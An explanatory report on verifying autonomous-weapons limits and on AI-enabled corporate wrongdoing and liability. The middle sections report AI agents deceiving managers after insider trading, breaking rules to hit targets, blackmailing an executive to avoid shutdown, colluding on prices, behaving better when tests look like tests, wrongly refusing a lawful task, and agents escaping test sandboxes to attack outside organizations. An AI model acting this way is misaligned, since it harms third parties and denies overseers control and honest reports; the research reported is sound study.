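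Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. The rise came mainly from Myanmar and Syria, which are not members of the mine treaty, and was not caused by the withdrawals. The treaty still has 162 parties, and Lebanon recently joined during a conflict. Members of the cluster munitions treaty also still oppose those weapons. ICBL-CMC, the campaign against both weapons, reported in 2026 that states had condemned any use of cluster munitions, even as Thailand, a non-member, admitted using them.

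The five states left openly and gave the required six months' notice, so better inspections would not have kept them in. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons might also leave if Russia stayed out, and they could rearm much faster. A country that gives up mines needs factories and several years to rearm, whereas one that gives up autonomous targeting could write the software during the notice period and install it on its existing drones the day the notice expires.

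### Two identical drones

Suppose an army has two drones with identical hardware, and both can recognize a soldier. One shows its operator a picture and waits for approval before it attacks. The other did the same until a software update removed that step. A treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people would allow the first drone and ban the second.

An inspector could look for the difference in four places:

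- The hardware shows what a drone could do. A drone with no radio could not ask for approval, and one with a very weak processor could not recognize anybody. These two drones have both parts, and the approved one needs its processor to stay on target when jamming cuts the link.
- The code could show whether the program waits for approval. But the inspector would have to confirm that the code on paper is the code in the drone, and that nobody will change it next week. Reading the code would also teach a rival how to fool the weapon.
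- The test records could reveal trials in which drones attacked without approval. Large trials are hard to hide, but engineers can run many of them in simulation. Much of the testing for a lawful drone, such as checking how well it recognizes soldiers, would also serve the unlawful one.
- The attack logs could show whether an operator gave a command before each strike. They are the most direct evidence, but exist only after an attack, and the army that might have broken the rule is the one that keeps them.

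Inspectors solved a similar problem under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked much like the permitted SS-25, but it carried three nuclear warheads instead of one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the canister. No instrument can tell the two drones apart. Inventing a substitute would take expertise that few diplomats have, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI researchers should help lead the work.

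### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to make attack logs trustworthy. They accepted that inspectors cannot prove that a drone has no autonomous mode, so inspectors would instead check after a particular attack that a person had ordered it. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban, and had in mind a treaty that requires a human decision for every strike.

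Their system works as follows:

1. The operator's console records the images on the screen, the commands it receives, a video of the operator's hands, and codes from physical keys that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, software turns the record into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash.
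3. A sealed device on the console stores the hash and the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone may know how it works.
4. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the hash from the console. The order must come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the hashes periodically. The army keeps the records themselves.
6. If evidence suggests that an attack was autonomous, the organization asks for that record, computes its hash and compares it with the stored one.

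The best feature of this design is that the army reveals almost nothing unless someone challenges an attack, because a hash doesn't reveal tactics or code. The records could also show how long the operator looked at the screen, so an investigator could settle a dispute like the one over Lavender.

The proposal also has serious weaknesses. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after it was sealed, but the record could have been misleading from the start. An operator could press the button whenever the software prompted them to, or an army could feed the console staged video. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command.

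The design also suits a reusable aircraft that fires missiles better than the cheap drones that now matter most, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own glass box. Jamming could stop the console's hash from reaching the weapon, so an army that obeyed the rule would have gaps in its records that look like violations. Every remotely operated weapon would need to be on a register, but Ukraine alone makes drones by the million. An army that wanted to cheat would leave the boxes off some of its drones.

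Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, claimed that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together be enough, because no state would find the uncertain military gain worth the risk of exposure. That is plausible in peacetime, when a government that is caught loses allies and contracts. In a war for survival, the gain is less uncertain, and neither side is likely to admit inspectors. Russia and Ukraine have both had reason to try autonomous drones, and neither has much to fear from a critical report.

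Newer verification research, such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), mostly deals with AI development rather than autonomous weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes monitoring advanced chips and auditing large data centres. These methods rely on the fact that training the most capable models takes buildings full of equipment, but a program that recognizes soldiers needs far less and runs on a chip the size of a playing card.

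One technique that might carry over is cryptographic proof, which can in principle show that a specific program produced a specific output without revealing the program. Such proofs still take an enormous amount of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which one proof for a medium-sized language model took 803 seconds, and roughly estimates that the method multiplies the computing work by 500,000. A drone's vision software is much smaller, so an army might be able to produce proofs after a mission. But the proofs would show only that the declared program had run, and an inspector would still need to know that no other program was on board.

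### Limits that are easier to check

Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing limits on features that outsiders can see. States worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. The intermediate-range missile treaty similarly banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, even if they carried conventional warheads, because inspectors could check a missile more easily than its payload.

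Such a ban would prohibit both of the identical drones, but it would also take away a weapon that both armies in Ukraine depend on every day. Gubrud and Altmann observed in 2013 that a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be straightforward to verify. Few armies relied on small drones then. Hardly any army would accept the ban now, even though it is the easiest rule to check.

Caps on numbers are more realistic for large systems. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship and carrier tonnage of Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It had no inspections, perhaps because nobody can hide a battleship under construction. Together with later agreements, it restrained naval competition for about 14 years, until Japan, which resented its share, let the limits lapse. A similar cap would be useless for quadcopters, but one on large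 unmanned warships or bombers could reduce the risk of unintended escalation between fleets.

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is easier to agree on than to verify. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, the rule is simple, and leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision for themselves. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should control the decision, and the Senate's defence bill would write a similar rule into US law. But Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably couldn't observe what AI does inside another country's nuclear command system. Compliance is still likely, because leaders would gain little by breaking the rule unless they feared that a first strike might kill them before they could respond.

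### Keeping the weapons from armed groups

Governments also try to limit what armed groups can buy. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987, members restrict exports of missiles and large drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 has 42 members and covers a wider range of arms and civilian technology with military uses. Neither is legally binding, but members mostly comply because they don't want others to have the weapons, which is why Scharre and Lamberth call these regimes "security cartels".

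The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, binds its parties to refuse an export if they know that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or war crimes. For other exports, they must assess the risk of serious violations and of diversion. The treaty could stop a member from selling a weapon like the Harpy to a government that passes arms to militias. But it covers only listed categories of conventional arms, such as combat aircraft, missiles and small arms. Commercial drones and targeting software fit none of these categories well. Russia never signed the treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

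Export controls are better at slowing the spread of technologies that are hard to make. They have worked well for nuclear weapons, and much less well for drones. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Ukraine's military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U drone, which it described as choosing its own targets, ran on an American Nvidia processor despite sanctions. If a state under heavy sanctions can get the chips, a well-funded militia probably can too. Controls on complete weapons, military explosives and detonators are more promising than controls on chips or code, because those items have fewer civilian buyers and, unlike code, can't be sent electronically.

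### Whether an unverified norm restrains armies

Supporters of a treaty argue that it could work even if inspectors couldn't catch every cheat, because states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and on blinding lasers without any verification. An army that respects a norm doesn't write the forbidden tactic into its manuals, train soldiers in it or order the equipment, so it can't easily adopt the tactic in an emergency. The norm can also influence states that never joined the treaty. The United States changed its policy on cluster munitions partly because of a treaty it hadn't signed. Outsiders can do some of the checking, too. Gubrud and Altmann regard the campaigners' annual monitor as the de facto verification system for landmines and cluster bombs.

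Sceptics reply that the bans in this list required armies to give up little, whereas autonomy lets a drone reach its target through jamming. They can also cite Scharre and Lamberth's finding that fear of retaliation is what restrains armies in wartime. A soldier who smells gas knows that the enemy has used it, and his side can respond in kind. But soldiers hit by a drone can't tell whether it was autonomous, because the piloted version looks identical. Each side may then assume that the other is cheating and install the update that makes its own drones autonomous.

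The sceptics are probably right that limits would fail in a long war between well-matched armies, where the weapons are most useful and a violator loses least by being exposed. Limits have a better chance elsewhere, because most governments are not fighting such a war and many would rather not buy a weapon that their allies condemn. A ban on weapons that target people could keep those governments from buying them and large manufacturers from advertising them. The Mine Ban Treaty did much the same for landmines for nearly three decades, without the United States, Russia or China as members.

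## How AI changes corporate wrongdoing

AI can change corporate wrongdoing in at least four ways. Pricing software can keep prices high even if competitors have not agreed to do so. AI agents told to make money may break rules without being asked to. Companies need fewer employees, so they have fewer people who might refuse or report an unlawful order. Developers can lose track of what their own agents are doing.

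The evidence for these changes is uneven. Economists have found signs of the first in a real market, and the fourth happened to leading AI companies in 2026. The evidence for the second comes from simulations, and the third rests mostly on argument, though some experiments support it.

### Higher prices without an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program has a table with a row for every pair of prices that two competing firms might have charged in the last period, and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that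 price in that situation.

After each period, the program adjusts one estimate in its table towards the profit it just made plus the discounted value of its best option in the new situation. It picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate. The two programs could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

Calvano and his co-authors measured the result with a profit index:

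index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose each firm would earn $100 a day under ordinary competition and $200 if a single owner set both prices. If each earns $185, that is $85 of the $100 gap, so the index is 85%. An index of zero means ordinary competition, and 100% means the firms do as well as a perfect cartel.

The programs scored between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the index was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

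High profits don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program may not have learned that cutting its price would raise its profits. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both had returned to the old price after five to seven periods. The forced cut usually cost the first program about 3% or 4% of its discounted profits. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the index fell to 16%. Economists would expect the same of a real cartel, whose members keep prices high only because they fear losing later profits.

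The main weakness of the experiment is how long the programs took to learn. In a typical setting, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models need far less time. They had GPT-4 set each firm's prices in nearly the same simulated market and told it in plain English to maximize long-run profit. Within 300 periods, prices and profits were well above the competitive level. The agents saw each other's prices but had no other contact, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

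Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects on prices. Agents told not to take actions that "undermine profitability" charged more than agents reminded that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and their profits were close to a monopoly's. This may be because they were trying to avoid price wars, which they mentioned more often in their written plans. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war and ran it again. The agent then charged more.

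In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. Average profit was 27.19, which is about 43% of the way from the competitive level (22.29) to the monopoly level (33.75). The median profit puts this index at about 60%, so some weak results must have pulled the average down. The problem persisted with the newer model, but the simulated market had only two firms and no new competitors.

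The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied these stations after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around mid-2017.

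Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, and might have raised their margins anyway. To account for this, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station would adopt the software, on the theory that head offices help to pay for new technology. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adoption raised margins by about 15%. A station that had earned eight cents a litre over its costs, for example, would now earn a little over nine.

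Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%. Better forecasts of demand should help a station whether or not it has competitors, so they don't explain this pattern well. Stations in these markets also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

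This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but not that programs taught themselves to collude. The researchers could not see whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product. If they had, the vendor might have been coordinating them. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands.

Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could look for programs that keep prices high without an agreement by testing pricing software in simulated markets and flagging any program that punishes price cuts. Such testing is easier than finding out what a manager was thinking. But the experiments with language models show that a program could pass the test and behave differently after its owner changed one sentence of its instructions.

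### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, claiming that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and so helped them raise rents together. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software to set rents for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

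Unlike the programs in Calvano's study, which shared only their prices, the landlords allegedly gave private information to a common supplier that advised all of them. Cartels have long used go-betweens like this, and competition law already covers them. The software adds scale, since thousands of buildings can receive a new recommendation every day without anyone holding a meeting.

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported a judge's approval the following May. The software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to set rents. Real Estate News (2025) lists further terms:

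- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limit price decreases.
- Its models may not analyse any area smaller than a state.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information.
- It must accept a court-appointed monitor.

The company paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

Renters also sued and did obtain money, though from the landlords. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, a Swedish article drawing on Bloomberg, reports that a judge in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements with 41 companies, worth a total of $359.9 million. The landlords also denied wrongdoing. The class covers millions of people who rented at any time during a seven-year period. If five million of them shared the fund equally, each would get about $72 before legal fees. RealPage is not part of these settlements, and Realtid reports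 that the case against it continues.

A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the federal settlement with RealPage "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Taft described a similar effect without calling it bad, telling landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could continue "mostly with business as usual".

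The ban on confidential data addresses the central complaint, so "green light" seems too strong. But landlords can still all use the same software, and the petrol study suggests that margins can rise even when competitors' prices are public. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether RealPage broke the law, and the case can't establish how much of any rent increase the software caused.

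### Agents told to make money

A company whose software raises prices might argue that nobody told the software to do so. Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, rejected that defence in 2026, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance", as quoted by Fish and colleagues. The question of whether the company is responsible also comes up when an AI agent breaks a rule while pursuing a lawful goal.

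The first well-known test of this came from Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deception by AI. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for an invented company. A manager told it that the company was struggling and needed better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about a secret merger, although the manager had made clear that trading on such information was illegal. GPT-4 made the trade in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and then usually gave the manager a false reason for it.

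GPT-4 is now an old model, and the scenario was highly artificial. The researchers wrote it so that the illegal trade was the obvious way out of trouble, and no real money was involved. The model made the trade less often when they reduced the pressure. The test showed that an agent could break a rule it had just read and then hide that it had done so, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary trading firm.

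Later tests cover more models and more kinds of business:

- *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that was easier to hit by breaking a rule. The share of runs with violations ranged from about 1% to 71%, and for nine of the models it was between 30% and 50%. Each task had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only rewarded it for doing so.
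- In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained small models to write sales pitches that simulated customers would prefer. Sales rose by about 6%, and deceptive claims rose by 14%. Deception appeared even when the instructions told the models to be truthful.
- Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put 16 models in charge of an invented company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.
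- In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had models run competing vending machines in a simulation and let them email each other. Fish and colleagues cite the result, which was that the models used these messages to collude on prices. Andon Labs described episodes of this rather than measuring how often it happened.

Researchers design such scenarios to tempt the model, so these figures don't estimate how often agents break the law at work. The blackmail test closed off gentler options. The vending agents had instructions to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance, which a human employee might also take as a hint that breaking rules was acceptable. The most useful finding is probably how much the models differ. If one model breaks the rules in 1% of runs and another in 71% on the same tasks, a company's choice of model matters a great deal, and the company has little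 excuse for never checking how its model behaves.

It is also unclear whether artificial settings make agents look worse or better than they are. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested. If models behave better when a situation looks like a test, the results may understate the problem.

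### Fewer people who can refuse

A large fraud usually needs many people, and any of them might refuse or report it. Suppose 20 employees must take part and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If AI agents do most of the work and only three employees are involved, the chance falls to 14%.

Real employees don't act independently, and many obey. At WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002, executives told accountants to record ordinary costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. Two of the accountants considered resigning but made the false entries anyway. The company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, later found the entries and took them to the board's audit committee. An AI agent could have made the same entries in seconds. The auditors might still have found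 the entries if the company had not replaced its auditors with software too.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the securities regulator. This suggests that losing employees would remove an important source of exposure. But most of the frauds came to light in other ways, which would remain.

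Experiments also suggest that people find it easier to cheat through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they instead set a program's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. This method let them get a dishonest result without asking for a lie. In another experiment, language models were much more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The stakes were small and nobody risked prison, so the study is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in companies.

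The strongest objection is that AI agents can also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. When Fish and colleagues were choosing a model for their pricing experiment, Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of three runs, writing that it was uncomfortable with advice that might manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities about apparent fraud when instructed to act boldly. Agents also leave detailed logs, which an investigator may find more reliable than a frightened employee's memory.

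But the Claude 2.1 refusals also show how weak this protection is. The model wrongly refused a lawful task, and the researchers went ahead with GPT-4, which had been best at setting prices. A company could switch models just as easily. It would not have to explain a dismissal or worry about a leak from the old model to a journalist, and it also controls the logs.

### Developers who lose track of their agents

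In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached other organizations without permission. In the other three changes, a company uses AI to make money and harms someone outside the company. In this one, the company may not know what its system has done, which makes it harder to say what kind of wrong the company has committed.

The OpenAI case shows that a developer can be slower than the victim to learn of an attack by its own agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

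After an investigation, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. No employee had asked for the attack, but OpenAI had told the agents to practise hacking and had relied on barriers that failed.

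Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. The first incident was in April, at least three months before the announcement. Anthropic either failed to notice for a long time or noticed and waited, so the delay alone doesn't establish that it hid anything. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

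Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer. During training on 20 September, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models.

Notice also came late for the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Delay matters particularly for such a system because, until its operators know about an intrusion, they can't check which records someone may have seen, close the gap or warn patients. An agent may cause an intrusion that nobody at the company wanted, but once the company knows, people there decide when to tell those affected. A long silence after that is ordinary corporate misconduct, even if the technology is new.

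The intrusions themselves are difficult to classify as crimes on the known facts, because hacking laws generally require that someone meant to gain access without permission, and an AI agent's aims are not an employee's intent. They count as accidents only if reasonable precautions would not have prevented the harm. That is hard to argue for Anthropic, which acknowledged setting up its tests wrongly, or for OpenAI, which was running hacking tests and so had an obvious reason to expect attempts to escape the test environment.

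The attack on Hugging Face and the escape on 20 September both seem best described as negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. OpenAI's defenders could reply that no one had seen so many agents cooperate in this way before, and that a court should not judge the precautions OpenAI took in July by what everyone learned in August. That is a fair defence of the attack, but a much weaker one of the escape, because by then OpenAI had published a report on how the earlier barriers had failed.

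## The case for punishing companies after harm

A court can already decide whether OpenAI was careless with its agents, without any new law. The laws on negligence, fraud and price-fixing apply whatever technology a company uses, so they cover AI agents just as they came to cover lorries and telephones. People who would rely mainly on liability and prosecution see this as a great advantage over rules written for particular models, which soon go out of date.

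They also argue that the company is usually best placed to prevent the harm. A developer knows its own model better than any official does, and it can test the model for longer, restrict access to it or decide not to release it. If the developer has to pay for any harm that follows, it has a reason to look for the cheapest precaution that works. This approach also imposes few costs and little paperwork on careful companies.

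The case for punishing companies after harm is weaker if they seldom get caught, or if they can escape blame because software caused the harm and no employee intended it.

### How American law reaches companies

In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a railroad was convicted because one of its managers paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The railroad objected that a company can't commit a crime, and that a fine would fall on shareholders who had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, reasoning that corporations carried on most business and that Congress could not control rebates if it could punish only individuals.

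Under the federal rule that grew out of this case, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of work and means, at least partly, to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is very junior, and usually even if the company had forbidden the conduct. The federal rule is much broader than the English rule that defeated the prosecution over the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

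A rule this broad gives companies little credit for trying to prevent crime, but the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 offer some. A judge starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the victims' loss and an amount from a table. The judge then multiplies it according to the company's culpability score, which starts at five points and falls by three if the company had an effective compliance programme. Those three points lower the fine from 1–2 times the base to 0.4–0.8 times, so on a base fine of $100 million the range could fall from $100–200 million to $40–80 million. But judges hardly ever grant this reduction. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received it. Compliance programmes matter more earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

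Executives can also be guilty of some crimes they knew nothing about. The president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, was convicted and fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation would have a defence. The doctrine applies mainly to food, medicines and other matters of public health, and no American statute extends it to AI.

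The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's financial reports, and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false one. But prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. The first chief executive charged under this provision, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

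Most large corporate cases never reach a jury. Instead, prosecutors settle, deferring or dropping charges against a company that pays and promises reform. They have good reason to do so, because criminal charges can destroy a company and harm innocent employees. When prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 over its shredding of Enron documents, its clients left, and thousands of employees who had never touched the documents lost their jobs. The firm had all but disappeared by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction. But when prosecutors settle, large companies may learn that they can always pay to avoid trial.

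### The deterrence sum

Consider a company that breaks the law whenever it expects to profit. If it gains *G*, has a chance *p* of getting caught and then pays a penalty *P*, its expected penalty is *p × P*. The penalty therefore deters it only if:

P > G ÷ p

Estimating *p* is hard because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) gets around this by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Those companies all suddenly had to find new auditors while journalists and investors looked hard at their accounts. The paper assumes that they had been no more likely than others to commit fraud. If frauds then came to light three times as often among Andersen's former clients, ordinary scrutiny must have been missing at least two frauds in three.

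Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that ordinary scrutiny exposes 33% of frauds, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. To deter a fraud that gains $100 million, the penalty would then have to exceed $300 million, or between $222 million and $417 million across the interval. These penalties are minimums, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. The estimate covers alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, and their four measures of misconduct gave results from 29% to 52%. It also comes from accounting around 2001, so the rate for misconduct by AI agents could be very different.

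Getting caught costs a company more than the fine. Dyck and colleagues use earlier estimates that a company loses 25% of its share value when a fraud comes to light, compared with 11% when it stays hidden. Part of that drop only corrects a price that the fraud had inflated, but some of it reflects lost trust, and the threat of losing trust also deters fraud.

The sum also treats the company as one person. A manager might collect three years of bonuses from a fraud and leave before shareholders pay the fine. No fine on the company would deter this manager, so deterrence requires the threat of prison or of losing the bonuses.

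### Volkswagen

Volkswagen equipped 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them. In 2014 university researchers in West Virginia measured the exhaust of cars on the road and got very different results from the official ones. American regulators made the fraud public in September 2015.

The emissions scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs, much of it in the United States. If the software saved a hypothetical €500 a car, the company gained €5.5 billion across 11 million cars. On those figures, Volkswagen should have expected the fraud to lose money unless the chance of getting caught was below about 18%.

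One likely reason Volkswagen took the risk is that earlier penalties had been small. It paid $120,000 in 1974 over devices that switched off emissions controls. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines paid $83 million in civil penalties for using software much like Volkswagen's, though they also had to spend much more on cleaner engines. A penalty can deter only if managers expect it when they make the decision, and nothing in the record suggested that cheating could cost €30 billion.

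Germany's own fine would have been too small to deter anyone, because a company that only has to return its gains loses almost nothing by breaking the law. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion, of which €995 million recovered profits and only €5 million was punishment.

The cases against individuals have been slow. In May 2025 a Braunschweig court convicted four former managers. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, according to iDNES.cz's *V Mnichově začal další soud ohledně emisního skandálu dieselgate*. The other two received suspended sentences, and all the verdicts are still under appeal. The last of the larger trials opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants, *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports. The court has set hearing dates until December 2028, according to cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre*.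 By then more than 13 years will have passed since the fraud became public.

The most senior people have lost little by comparison. Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, denies criminal responsibility, and the court has halted his case because he is too ill to stand trial. Rupert Stadler, who ran Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence of 21 months and had to pay €1.1 million. That judgment is final, according to cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten*. Volkswagen also agreed to accept €4.1 million from him, or 1.4% of the roughly €300 million in damage. MOZ's *Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that a German court ruled in October 2026 that the shareholders' approval of this deal was invalid, so he may still have to pay more.

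### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automated flight-control system had pushed the plane's nose down. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had decided how much training pilots needed without knowing all the facts about the system. At the same time, the department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and improved its compliance.

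Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine. Prosecutors set the fine at the bottom of the guidelines' range, equal to their estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. By the deterrence calculation, a fine equal to the gain is enough only if the company is certain to get caught. If the chance of getting caught was one in three, the fine would have had to exceed $731 million. The rest of the money went to airlines and the victims' families, and Boeing would have owed much of it anyway.

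On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, and after President Trump took office the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the terms of the new deal: another fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes.

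The two fines together are twice the estimated gain, which would deter a company that had at least an even chance of getting caught. The money for safety programmes is hardly a penalty, since Boeing keeps what the money buys. The families' money comes to about $1.3 million per victim, on top of their civil claims. By comparison, a jury awarded one family $29 million in August 2026, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

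O'Connor wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he had no power to refuse. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing entirely. They had reason to worry, since a jury in 2022 had acquitted the only person they charged, a former Boeing test pilot. Boeing's lawyer said at a hearing that more than 60 families supported the deal, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

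Other families appealed and lost on 31 March 2026. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. Cassell is not neutral, but O'Connor had ruled in 2022 that the department broke the law by failing to consult the families about the first agreement. The appeals court declined in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), so the prosecution is almost certainly over.

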